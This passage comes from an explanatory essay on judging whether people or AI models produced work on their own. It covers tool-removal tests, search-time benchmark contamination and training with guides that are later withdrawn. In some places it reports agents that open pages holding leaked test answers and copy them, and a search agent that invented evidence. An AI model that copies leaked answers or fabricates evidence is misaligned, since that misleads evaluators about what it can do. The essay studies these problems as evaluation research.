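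The distinction also casts some doubt on the tests in these experiments. The Turkish exam came in the same session as the practice, the programming quiz came straight after the coding tasks, and the final fractions came as soon as the chatbot was removed. By then the controls had been doing fractions alone for about ten minutes, while the others were just starting to work unaided and may have been annoyed at losing the chatbot. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. If it fades overnight, a test later in the week would not detect that someone had used the chatbot.

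Of the four studies, only the one at Middlebury tested people again after a week. The students didn't know they would be tested again. About 5% said they had looked up more about their topic in the meantime, and fewer than 1% said they had studied it.

### Solving a problem or studying its solution

Older research helps explain why working alone sometimes, but not always, improves later scores. In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave people pairs of words to remember. Some people read both words, while others saw the first word and one letter of the second and had to supply the rest. For example, they might have to think of a synonym for "rapid" beginning with *f*. People remembered the second word better when they had produced it themselves. This result, called the generation effect, is the best support for the idea that doing the work has a lasting effect that a later test can measure.

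Almost everyone asked to generate a word like "fast" can do it, but a student who has to generate a mathematical method may fail and then has nothing to remember. Researchers also have to make sure that students generate the method themselves. In the classroom experiments in *Gaining Mathematical Understanding*, students' laptops showed the correct answer after each practice task, except for tasks that asked for a formula, because students could have used the formula they were shown instead of constructing one.

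Beginners can learn more from studying a supplied solution than from working one out. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who solved a series of problems with students who studied worked examples, each followed by a similar problem to solve. The second group finished practice sooner, and later solved problems of the same type faster and with fewer mistakes. Sweller's explanation is that a beginner searching for the answer has little attention left to notice the general method. The advantage did not extend to problems with a different structure, and later studies found that it shrinks, and can reverse, as learners become more skilled.

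Help written by a chatbot can work in the same way. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. The learning gain was 17% for those who received help from ChatGPT and 1.85% for those who received none. Like the worked examples, this help was meant to be studied. Most of the Turkish students wanted the answer from their plain chatbot, although they could also ask it for explanations.

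Trying and failing to solve a problem can also be useful, provided that someone explains the solution afterwards. Manu Kapur calls this productive failure. In two randomised studies published in 2014, he had some students try to solve problems about an unfamiliar mathematical concept before a teacher taught it, while others had the lesson first. Both groups learned the procedure well, but those who tried first understood the concept better and applied it more successfully to new problems. In the second study, a further group examined other students' failed attempts before the lesson. This group did better than the students who had the lesson first, but not as well as those who had made their own attempts.

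Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined the results of 53 studies in 2021 and found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for solving problems before instruction. By the same conversion as before, a cutoff halfway between the two groups' averages on the later test would correctly identify a student's method about 57% of the time.

Productive failure makes it harder to infer from a student's later unaided performance who produced an earlier correct answer. The students who gained most had usually got the problem wrong at first and then received the solution from a teacher. A student who copied a homework answer after an hour of real but unsuccessful effort might also do very well on a later unaided test, even though the homework answer was someone else's.

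Working alone is most likely to predict later skill when students know enough to succeed, the test calls for the same reasoning as the homework, and students who had help copied the answer without studying it. Suppose a class already knows how to count seatings at a round table, and the only new idea in the seating problem is to treat the pair as one person. Students who find that idea themselves will probably remember it better than those who copied the number 72. In a class that has never counted seatings at a round table, most students who work alone will get stuck. Classmates who study a full solution and then try a second problem will probably do better on Friday's test, unless the teacher goes through the solution with everyone before then.

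## Taking tools and search away from AI models

AI researchers usually run an access removal test on a saved copy of a model, called a checkpoint. They give it the same questions twice, once with a tool and once without.

In the aided test, the model's instructions describe a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, and explain how to request it. When the model writes a request, a separate program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. For the unaided test, researchers delete the tool's description and try to keep everything else the same, including the questions, the scoring and the limit on how much the model can write.

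### Removing a tool and blocking it

Researchers could instead leave the tool's description in place and refuse every request to use it, which can give very different results from removing the description. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, compared the two tests on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their tool crops and enlarges the part of an image that the model selects.

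| Model | Tool not mentioned | Tool described but blocked | Tool working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

Qwen3-VL scored 8.2 points higher with the working tool than with no tool mentioned. An examiner who took its score with the tool blocked as its unaided score would have calculated a gain of 21.2 points, but 13 of those points were there only because blocking the tool had lowered the score. Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers had not explicitly trained it to use this tool, did best when the tool wasn't mentioned.

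Blocking a tool shows how well a model performs when the tool fails, which matters to anyone who relies on the model. But this test is more like the experiments in which Liu and colleagues took away people's chatbot without warning than like a closed-book exam.

### Practising with a zoom tool

Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what models learn when developers train them with a tool. They trained both models by reinforcement learning on about 15,000 image questions and rewarded only correct final answers. They tested each model with and without the tool at 21 checkpoints, from the start of training to the end, on six benchmarks that depend on fine visual detail.

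The aided score is the unaided score plus the gain, so any improvement in it has two parts:

*change in aided score = change in unaided score + change in gain*

Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 64% without a tool and from 55% to 70% with it. Of the 15-point rise with the tool, 14 points would have appeared without it, and the other point comes from the tool's benefit growing from 5 points to 6.

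Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over the whole of training. The change in the gain from the tool made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, so most of the improvement appeared even without the tool. These shares count decreases in the gain as well as increases. Qwen3-VL's gain shrank because its unaided accuracy improved faster than its aided accuracy, so its 22% measures how much less the tool came to matter.

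A gain can also hide how often a tool helped and how often it did harm. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool and 67 with it. The table shows one way this could happen, using the four categories from the study.

| | Model used the tool | Model didn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without access, right with access | 9 | 2 |
| Right without access, wrong with access | 3 | 1 |

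The gain is 9 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 7 points, although access changed the result on 15 questions. The right-hand column contains questions on which the model was given the tool's description but never used the tool. The model's answers can still change because the instructions are different.

Each of the four numbers is also a product of three rates. In this example, the model fails 40% of the questions without the tool, uses the tool on 75% of those, and gets 30% of the questions right when it does, so 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.30 gives the 9%. Researchers can therefore tell whether a tool corrected few answers because the model failed few questions without it, seldom used it on those questions, or used it badly.

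In both models, training mainly reduced the harm from the tool. Qwen2.5-VL made fewer errors caused by the mere presence of the tool's description, and Qwen3-VL made fewer errors after using the tool. The number of answers the tool corrected stopped growing early in one model and fell in the other. The tool worked little better than before on questions that a model failed unaided both at the start and later.

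Ma and colleagues then looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL could not answer without the tool before or after training, and still got wrong after training with the tool available. It had not used the tool on 271 of them. The researchers examined 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have used the tool on 82. On the other 99 of the 370 questions, it zoomed in but chose the wrong part of the image 52 times. In another 37 cases, it enlarged the right part, where a person could see the answer, and still answered incorrectly.

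The study's most useful result for an examiner is that nobody could have told from the unaided scores alone which copy of a model had practised with the tool. As a control, Ma and colleagues trained further copies of both models in the same way but without the tool, and tested them unaided. Qwen2.5-VL finished at 64.4% without tool practice and 63.6% with it, and Qwen3-VL finished at 67.8% without and 68.1% with. The average difference over all 21 checkpoints was less than two points.

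This may not hold for other tools. A zoom tool only enlarges an image the model already has, whereas a search engine supplies facts the model may never have encountered. Both models were also small by current standards, with seven and eight billion parameters.

### The same scores with very different tool use

Aided scores can be just as uninformative about tool use. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, made three versions of Qwen2.5-VL that could zoom into images and run code. They first trained each version on worked examples that differed in how many times the solver used a tool. They then gave all three the same reinforcement learning, again rewarding only correct answers, and tested them on 6,431 questions.

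| Tool uses in the worked examples | Attempts that used a tool | Score with tools | Score without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Four or more | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

One model used a tool in three quarters of its attempts and another almost never did, yet their scores differ by less than two points with tools and are also close without them. The difference in tool use is visible only in the log of tool calls. A model that scores no higher with tools may therefore still have used them. It may have used them for things it could do anyway, or they may have helped on some questions and hurt equally often on others.

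Before reinforcement learning, the models had behaved very differently. The version trained on examples with four or more tool uses scored 43.5% with tools and 63.5% without them. Hu and colleagues think it did worse with tools because the examples contained too little reasoning before each tool call. Reinforcement learning removed most of the 20-point gap, largely because the model almost stopped using tools.

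### Search benchmarks with search switched off

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions, each written to require a search through a long series of web pages. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of them correctly when researchers switched off search and every other tool.

That figure counts a question as answered if any of four attempts succeeds, so a model that gets a question right one time in four has a 68% chance of getting credit for it. But the answers are short, specific names and dates that are hard to guess, so even occasional success suggests the model has relevant knowledge. Across six models and four benchmarks, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

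With search, MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar BrowseComp scores of 73% and about 70%. Without it, MiniMax scored about 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4%, so search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers then ran a test similar to the one with the blocked zoom tool. They used a fixed library of documents for BrowseComp questions and deleted every document that supported the right answer. The agents could still search as much as they liked, but they found only irrelevant or misleading pages. All six models in this test did worse than they had without search. Their average fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, and MiniMax's from 44.5% to 8.0%.

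*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents often guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it. The logs partly support this interpretation. More than half of the search queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page it had retrieved. When agents retrieved evidence for the correct answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

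However, misleading pages can lead an agent away from an answer it would have given by itself, and an agent told to search may hesitate to give an answer it can't confirm. MiniMax's closed-book score is therefore much better evidence of what it can answer alone than the 8.0%, which is evidence of how it handles a bad library.

### New questions about recent events

The researchers wrote 335 new questions, called LiveBrowseComp, to test how well agents search when they can't rely on memory. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, drawn from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software flaws. The researchers left out events that had received wide attention and dropped any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

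Every model scored below 2% on these questions closed-book. With search, the eleven models in the main test averaged 28.0% to 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Nine of them scored 27 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. The gap was 23 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and only 14 for v3.2, an older DeepSeek model.

To check whether the new questions were harder than the BrowseComp ones, the researchers asked a separate group of people to try both sets using web search. Participants had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and spent about the same time on both sets.

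This is good evidence that the agents' BrowseComp scores depended partly on what they had learned in training, whether from contaminated data or from general knowledge. But memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If it did, MiniMax's score should have fallen furthest, since its closed-book score was far above those of the other five models in the blocked-search test. Its score fell by 32 points, while that of GLM 5.1, which had a closed-book score of 23.3%, fell by 34. Agents may also have more trouble than people finding obscure pages only a few weeks old.

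The models' ranking changed less than their scores. Models that did well on BrowseComp still tended to do well on the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation between BrowseComp and a similar Chinese benchmark was 0.87.

### Searching for facts a model already has

MiniMax answered 44.5% of BrowseComp correctly in the closed-book test. This shows what it could do without search, but not whether it answered those questions from memory when it could search. *LiveBrowseComp* also notes that a correct closed-book answer doesn't prove memorisation, since a model might work it out from other things it has learned.

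Models do search for things they could answer alone. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Search-R1, the search agent that invented evidence in an earlier example. It searched on every question, yet without search it answered 27.6% of the same questions correctly. An examiner who assumed that it searched only when its memory was not enough would have been wrong about all of the questions in that 27.6%.

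Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, found a similar habit using a stricter test of what a model can do alone. They picked questions that the original model had answered correctly without tools in all five attempts. A version trained with the Search-R1 method still used a tool on 84% of them. A version trained with the researchers' own method used one on 34% and answered more of the questions correctly.

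The difference comes from how each method assigns credit. Ordinary outcome-based training rewards a needless search whenever the final answer is right. Kumar and colleagues divide an attempt into segments at the points where the model calls a tool, summarises the result and gives its answer. A second part of the system, called a critic, estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each of these points. The credit for a segment is the change in that estimate:

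*credit for a segment = estimated chance of success after it − estimated chance before it*

Suppose the critic's estimate starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.7 after a useful search, so the search gets a credit of 0.4. The model then leaves a key fact out of its summary, the estimate drops to 0.5, and the summary gets a credit of −0.2. If the answer is still correct, the final segment gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The credits add up to 0.7, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting estimate of 0.3. A search on a question the model can already answer barely changes the estimate, so it gets almost no credit.

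This training left the models' unaided abilities almost unchanged. The larger model's unaided score went from 74.2% to 74.3% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.6% to 91.4% on grade-school mathematics. No unaided score changed by more than 0.3 points in either model size. So practice with tools doesn't have to weaken a model's own skills, the way practice with a plain chatbot weakened the Turkish students'. It didn't strengthen them here, but unaided accuracy rose a great deal in the zoom study, which tested models on the kind of question they had trained on. Kumar and colleagues mostly used general tests, on which there was less reason to expect improvement.

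Kumar and colleagues also forced their models to call a tool on 200 questions that the models could answer without it, then replaced the tool's output. The larger model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.0% with an empty result, 79.5% with an irrelevant passage, and 78.0% with meaningless text. These losses are much smaller than those of the agents that searched the library after its evidence was removed, so a blocked or broken tool doesn't distort every model's score equally.

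Some developers train models to avoid needless searches, which should make it easier to infer from a log how a model reached its answer. Lin and colleagues train theirs to first write whether it can answer without searching. If it writes that it can, it answers from memory, and otherwise it searches. Their model searched more than a third less than Search-R1 and was about two percentage points less accurate. Simply deducting reward for each search worked less well, because the models then skipped searches they needed.

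The labels these methods use are rather loose. *MMSearch-R1* treats a question as answerable without search if even one of eight attempts without it succeeds, while Lin and colleagues require half of the attempts to succeed. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts can answer alone, but on any given attempt it probably would not.

A search in the log doesn't prove that the answer depended on the results. An agent that suspects the answer before it searches, and ignores most of what it finds, leaves much the same list of queries as one that learns the answer from a page. To tell the two agents apart, researchers have to alter the original attempt, as Cheng and colleagues did.

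### When removing tools raises the score

The gain in the earlier examples was sometimes negative, and negative gains are common in agents that solve mathematics and science problems. Such an agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model, carries out its tool requests and reports the results. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode. They tested each harness with two models on a set of graduate-level science questions and on AIME 26, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

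Without tools, accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons using ZeroClaw, as one would expect if the tools were useful, but rose in three of the four using OpenCode. The clearest rise was for the model Kimi-K2.6 on AIME 26. It made four attempts at each problem, and 104 of the 120 attempts were correct with tools, compared with 116 without them.

But the model solved all 30 problems at least once with tools, and only 29 without them. Without tools, it got all four attempts right on each of those 29 problems, for 116 correct attempts, and failed all four on the remaining one. So although tools made the model less reliable overall, it may have needed them for one problem. With only four attempts per problem, a single success could also be luck.

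Zhou and colleagues found the same mixture on the science questions when they compared complete agents with a model answering directly. Working alone, Qwen3.5-27B solved 159 of the 198 questions with one attempt at each. Each of three harnesses solved between 8 and 13 questions that the model had missed, but failed on between 18 and 36 that it had solved. A harness may therefore help on particular questions even when it lowers the overall score.

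Removing the tools also shortened and simplified the instructions, so the higher scores don't show that the tools themselves hurt performance. The model may have done better because it no longer had to follow instructions about how to request tools. Researchers would need to test a version with equally long instructions and no tools to separate the two effects.

If a model scores higher without its tools, its overall success did not depend on them, but it may still have used them. To find out whether the tools affected a particular answer, a researcher has to compare several attempts at that question with and without them, and read the log.

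### Agents that find the answers online

Usually nobody knows for certain whether an agent worked out an answer or copied it. But sometimes the log shows that the agent opened a web page containing the test question and its answer. Researchers can then use the log to check what they would have concluded from the unaided test.

Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, gave the first formal account of this problem in 2025 and called it search-time contamination. They looked for it by checking whether an agent had retrieved pages from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that this check misses copies on forums and exam-preparation sites. It can also raise false alarms, since a dataset's page may not show the answers.

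Wang and colleagues therefore examined the content of the pages too. They used six sets of medical questions and mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose queries, pages and reasoning can all be inspected. They first searched the results for addresses of sites known to carry test questions. Then they measured the longest run of text that each page shared with the question, and asked another model to judge whether the page revealed the answer. On one set of questions that people had checked by hand, this method found 83% of the leaked answers with no false positives.

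The worst case was MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found the answer and 79% of the time one step later. Steps without a provisional answer count as wrong, which exaggerates the jump. In one attempt at a question from a different set, the agent was reasoning towards a diagnosis when it opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, and immediately switched to the answer printed there.

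Finding a page from a benchmark's website did not reliably help the agent. On two of the six sets, it did worse on questions where such pages turned up than on the others. Finding the question without its answer didn't consistently help either. A log that shows only web addresses can therefore make an honest attempt look suspicious.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to four percentage points. The largest effect was on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions where no suspicious address appeared. The estimate is rough because it compares scores on different sets of questions, and suspicious addresses may have appeared more often for easier ones.

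They also switched search off. The agent's scores fell by 2.3 to 14.9 points, with the largest drop on MedMCQA, where it had scored 87.3% with search. Much of that drop is not due to cheating, because an agent without search loses honest research as well as leaked answers. If the agent would otherwise have answered 72.5% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly, its usual rate without search, leaked answers account for about 5 of the 14.9 points.

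### Checking the unaided test against the log

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test on commercial agents, using the first 100 questions of MedQA, which come from medical licensing exams.

| Agent | Questions for which it opened a page with the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | not tested | 87% |

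Search raised Gemini's score by only two points, but on 60 of the 100 questions, Gemini had opened a page that contained both the question and the answer.

These figures allow an estimate of the likelihood ratio for a pass without search. Gemini failed only three questions without search. If all three were among the 60 with leaked answers, it passed 95% of those and 100% of the other 40, so the ratio in favour of a clean attempt is 100/95, or about 1.05. If all three were among the other 40, it passed 92.5% of those and 100% of the leaked ones, so the ratio is about 0.93. In either case, a pass without search is almost no evidence of whether the agent had seen the answer the first time.

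A failure without search is more informative about the particular question. Gemini missed three questions without search and only one with it, so it answered at least two of those three correctly when it could search. It probably needed something it found online for those two, though it could also have been lucky.

The log is also limited here because Gemini doesn't reveal its full reasoning. The researchers had only its answers, summaries and the pages it visited. They could tell that Gemini had seen the answer to 60 questions, but not how often it relied on what it saw. Given its closed-book score, it could have answered at least 57 of them by itself.

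It isn't always clear what should count as a leak. Valyu showed no leakage on MedQA, possibly because it appears to search restricted collections such as PubMed, a database of medical research, rather than the open web. But on PubMedQA, a set of questions written from articles in that database, its leakage rate was 78%. Finding the relevant article is a good way for a doctor to answer a research question, but it is a shortcut on a benchmark meant to test reasoning about the article's data.

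### Recent scores with and without tools

Developers often publish scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The scores for Grok 4, an older xAI model, come from Wang and colleagues. Those for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results on the benchmark. LLM Reference took the scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 in *HLE With Tools* from the developer's own report in October 2026.

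| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |

DeepSeek's model trails Anthropic's by less than 5 points with tools and by 14 points without them. A buyer who will always give the model a search engine may not care about the 14-point gap. It matters more to someone who wants to know how much the model can contribute when no web page has the answer.

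To guard against leaked answers, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another Claude model read every transcript, and marked answers wrong if they were confirmed to have come from such a source. This is a more precise test than turning search off, because the model can still do honest research. It depends on the list of blocked sites being fairly complete and on the reviewing model recognising leaks.

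Search alone also doesn't explain the gains. Claude Mythos Preview could run code as well as search, and it could work through as many as three million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) by repeatedly condensing its earlier work. DeepSeek's report doesn't specify which tools its model had. A model may therefore have gained from an exact calculation, more time to think or a fact it looked up, and only the looked-up fact would have come from somebody else's document.

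## AI models trained with help that is later withdrawn

Someone who tests a finished model usually doesn't know how it acquired its skills, but the researchers who train it do, because they decide what help it gets and when the help stops. They can also train another copy from the same starting point without any help. If the copy that had help later does as well alone as the copy that never had it, then good unaided performance doesn't show that a model learned without help.

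### Guides that disappear during training

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave models written guides and then took the guides away. One of their main tests was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a tomato and putting it in the bin. According to the heating guide, the agent should pick up the exact object named in the task before using the microwave. The guides contain general advice and no answers to particular tasks, so they are more like the Turkish tutor's hints than a copied solution.

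The researchers train the models with reinforcement learning for 180 steps, in three equal stages. At the start, the prompt contains all six guides. Every ten steps, the researchers test the current model on tasks matched to each guide, with and without guidance, and call the gain the guide's helpfulness. They drop any guide whose helpfulness is zero or negative and rank the others. They keep at most three guides in the second stage and none in the third, so the model has to do the tasks without guidance for the last 60 steps.

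The guides typically became more helpful during training, then less so. Early on, the model followed them poorly, so they made little difference. It then learned to use them, and by the end it did about as well without them.

A SKILL0 model with three billion parameters completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks when tested without guides. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which never had guides, completed 79.9%. SkillRL, which keeps its guides in the prompt during the test, completed 82.4%. Lu and colleagues ran SkillRL at this size without its preliminary training and without updating its guides, which gave SKILL0 an advantage. With seven billion parameters, the two methods were about level, at 89.8% for SKILL0 and 89.9% for SkillRL. On questions that require search, the larger SkillRL model scored 47.1% and the larger SKILL0 model scored 44.4%.

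Lu and colleagues also changed the treatment of the guides while leaving the rest of the training alone. These are the results for the smaller model on ALFWorld:

| Guides during training | Score with guides | Score without guides |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn in stages (SKILL0) | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Withdrawn in stages, without dropping unhelpful ones early | 81.6% | 78.9% |
| All six kept throughout | 85.9% | 72.6% |
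| None at any point | not tested | 78.9% |

The model that kept its guides throughout training scored almost the same as SKILL0 when both had guides, but 15 points lower when neither did. Its dependence on the guides therefore showed only when they were removed. Most of the drop came from a few types of task. Without guides, its success rate fell from 95.2% to 25.8% on heating tasks but stayed at about 90% on simple pick-and-place tasks. It also did worse alone than the model that had never seen a guide, much as the students who practised with a plain chatbot did worse than the controls.

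A large drop is therefore good evidence that a model relied on its guides, but a model whose performance doesn't drop may still have been trained with them. The SKILL0 model, for example, did slightly better without its guides.

Two of the models in the table scored 78.9% alone, although one had trained with guides and the other had not. The model trained with guides was better at cleaning tasks (98.3% against 80.1%) and worse at examining objects under a lamp (45.0% against 67.8%). But an examiner who saw these scores could not tell which model had trained with guides without first training models of both kinds.

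### Withdrawing each guide when the model is ready

SKILL0 measures how much the guides help but uses that measurement only to decide which ones to keep, so a success earns the same credit whether or not it depended on a guide. In *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts the same task several times in each round of training, sometimes with a guide and sometimes without. *SKILLC* leaves the reward unchanged but compares the attempts made with and without the guide to adjust how much credit each one gets.

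Suppose three of four attempts with the guide succeed, but only one of four without it. Ordinary training compares all eight attempts with a single average, so every success gets the same credit of 1. SKILLC adds a second comparison, in which each attempt is compared only with others made under the same conditions. Here the one success without the guide earns about 1.7, and each success with it earns about 0.6. SKILLC then raises the credit for all attempts without the guide and lowers it for all attempts with the guide by the same amount, which shrinks to zero as the gap between the two success rates closes. Finally, it combines the result with the usual credit.

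The researchers use the same gap to decide when to remove a guide. They measure it on separate tasks every ten steps, smooth it over time, and permanently remove a guide once it stops helping. The paper calls this schedule wholly data-driven, but its appendix also describes a preset maximum number of guides, which falls from six to three to zero as in SKILL0. SKILLC removed its guides sooner than that limit required, with two left by step 100 and none by step 150.

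With a seven-billion-parameter model, SKILLC completed 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks without guides, compared with 85.9% for SKILL0. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 74.0% and 70.9%. The improvement was uneven, with success rising from 55.5% to 88.9% on tasks with two objects but falling from 100% to 88.5% on the simplest tasks.

The paper's most useful result for an examiner is that GiGPO, a competing method that refines reinforcement learning and uses no guides, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld. Someone trying to tell from these scores which model had practised with guides would do no better than guessing.

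In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) ran SKILL0 and ordinary reinforcement learning on a newer model with four billion parameters and found that guidance left the model worse off. The table shows the ALFWorld scores from all three papers, with every model tested without guides.

| Study | Never had guides | Had guides that were later withdrawn |
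|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| Lin, Kuai and colleagues | 77.6% (ordinary), 90.8% (GiGPO) | 85.9% (SKILL0), 90.6% (SKILLC) |
| Liu, He and colleagues | 92.0% | 81.0% |

The model that had guides scored higher unaided in the top row, but the model that never had them scored higher in the bottom row. Liu, He and colleagues trained each model only once and had to adapt SKILL0's code to their own software, so their result may understate what SKILL0 can do. Even so, an examiner who had learned from the first study that high scores suggest guided practice would have misjudged the models in the third.

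### Tools that a model stops using

In SKILL0 and SKILLC, the researchers take the help away, but a model can also stop using help without being made to. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a vision-language model on 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional positions of objects in photographs, such as which of two objects is higher. The model could zoom in on any part of the image, and the reward depended only on the final answer. It used the zoom in about 20% of its attempts at first and about 2% by the end of training, while its accuracy on a separate set of 5,250 questions rose to 59.2%.

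The finished model hardly zooms, so Kim and colleagues tested whether the tool had helped at all. They banned zooming throughout the training and testing of another copy, which reached 58.1%. They conclude that the early zooming worked like scaffolding, a support that is removed once it is no longer needed.

A difference of 1.1 points between two training runs could easily be chance, but a further set of runs is more convincing. The researchers suspected that their models were repeating the same few lines of reasoning and zooming in on the same places, so they added a term to the training objective that discourages overly predictable word choices. Accuracy rose to 62.9% with the tool available, although the model again almost stopped zooming, compared with 57.8% with the tool banned. The model still reached 62.5% when the researchers applied the term for only the first 60 of about 100 steps.

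A bonus for using the tool had the opposite effect on behaviour and little effect on accuracy. The model came to zoom in on every question, and its log looks completely different from that of the model that scored 59.2%, but its own score was only slightly higher, at 59.9%.

These results suggest that early help can improve later performance with almost no help. They are weaker evidence about a model with no history of help, because every copy started from Mini-o3, which its developers had already trained to zoom. Even the banned copy had therefore once had the tool. The other copies could also still zoom during the final tests, though they rarely did.

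### Which kinds of help a model can absorb

A model can't learn to do without some kinds of help, however long it practises. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains why for tools that work on images. A model often receives a lower-resolution version of a photograph, while its tools work on the original. If a shop sign in the photograph is still legible in the model's version, the model could learn to read it without a text-reading tool. If the letters have blurred together, it can't, because the information it needs is only in the original.

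The researchers can tell these cases apart by running the tool on the reduced image. They call a question computation-bound if the tool's output still leads the model to the right answer, and information-bound if it doesn't.

They then trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one with tools and one without, and repeated the experiment four times. To measure what the first copy had absorbed, they took questions that the tools could help with and calculated:

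*absorption rate = share of questions that the copy trained with tools answers alone and the copy trained without them gets wrong*

On computation-bound questions, this rate peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14%. On information-bound questions it stayed at about 2%, which the researchers regard as noise. When they gave the model larger images that included the missing detail, it absorbed almost as much on those questions as on the others, so the obstacle had been the image size and not the difficulty of the questions.

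The rate probably overstates absorption somewhat. Two copies will differ on some questions by luck, and the rate doesn't subtract the questions that only the copy trained without tools gets right. The 2% figure doesn't fully correct for this, because neither copy has much chance of answering a question about letters it can't see.

Cui and colleagues raised the rate to 42% by teaching absorption directly. Over the first 500 of 600 training steps, they gradually stopped showing the model the output of the tools it called. When an output was withheld, the model had to write its own prediction of it and continue from there. The tool still ran in the background, and the model received extra reward for matching its output. Withdrawing the tools suddenly at step 250 gave a rate of 27%, and penalizing the model for each tool use gave 13%.

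If a model once read a sign correctly with a tool and later fails without it, the examiner should first check whether the sign is legible in the image the model receives. If it isn't, the model needed the tool for information, and the failure isn't evidence of whether it can reason about what it sees. The same would apply if Sissi, the baggage inspector, failed without her new scanner. A correct answer about an illegible sign would suggest that the model made a lucky guess or had seen the question before.

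### Citing a guide that isn't there

All the tests so far use scores, which give little evidence about a model's history. Liu, He and colleagues found better evidence in what models write while they work.

Researchers studied a common way of teaching a model to do without a guide. The model first attempts many tasks with the guide in its prompt. The researchers keep the successful attempts, delete the guide from the prompt, and train the model to reproduce what it wrote. But some of those attempts mention the guide. In one, the model explains that it has to create a file because the task guidance requires it. Training on such an attempt without the guide teaches the model to cite a document it can't see.

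Between 18% and 75% of the successful attempts cited a guide, depending on the model and the task. After training, models cited an absent guide in 12% to 46% of their test attempts. One began a household task with "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp", although its prompt contained no skills (the developers' word for guides). Another version of the model, trained on corrected text, took the same first step without citing a guide.

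A second AI model found these references, and people who checked a sample agreed with it in 255 of 260 cases. The references include named strategies that only the guide could have supplied, such as a "Destination First Policy". Counting only explicit claims about absent instructions gives much lower rates on some tasks. For the smaller model on ALFWorld, the rate falls from 16% to 4%.

One of the experiments allows a direct comparison between a score and a citation as evidence of how a model was trained. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 773 successful attempts made without a guide, and another on 773 made with a guide that they then deleted. They tested both copies on the same 274 ALFWorld tasks.

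| Attempts used in training | Tasks completed | Attempts that cited an absent guide |
|---|---|---|
| Made without a guide | 54.7% | 0% |
| Made with a guide, then deleted | 82.5% | 18.6% |

Suppose an examiner sees one attempt and thinks each copy equally likely to have produced it. A success favours the copy that had the guide by a likelihood ratio of 82.5/54.7, or about 1.5, which raises that copy's probability from 50% to 60%. Citing a guide is much stronger evidence. The other copy never did so in 274 attempts, so its true rate is probably no higher than about 1.1%. The likelihood ratio is then at least 17, which raises the probability to at least 94%.

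The success rate is even less useful if the examiner has to consider other kinds of training. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without guides, completed 92.0% of the tasks. That score is closer to the guided copy's than to the unguided copy's, even though the model never cited a guide in its written reasoning.

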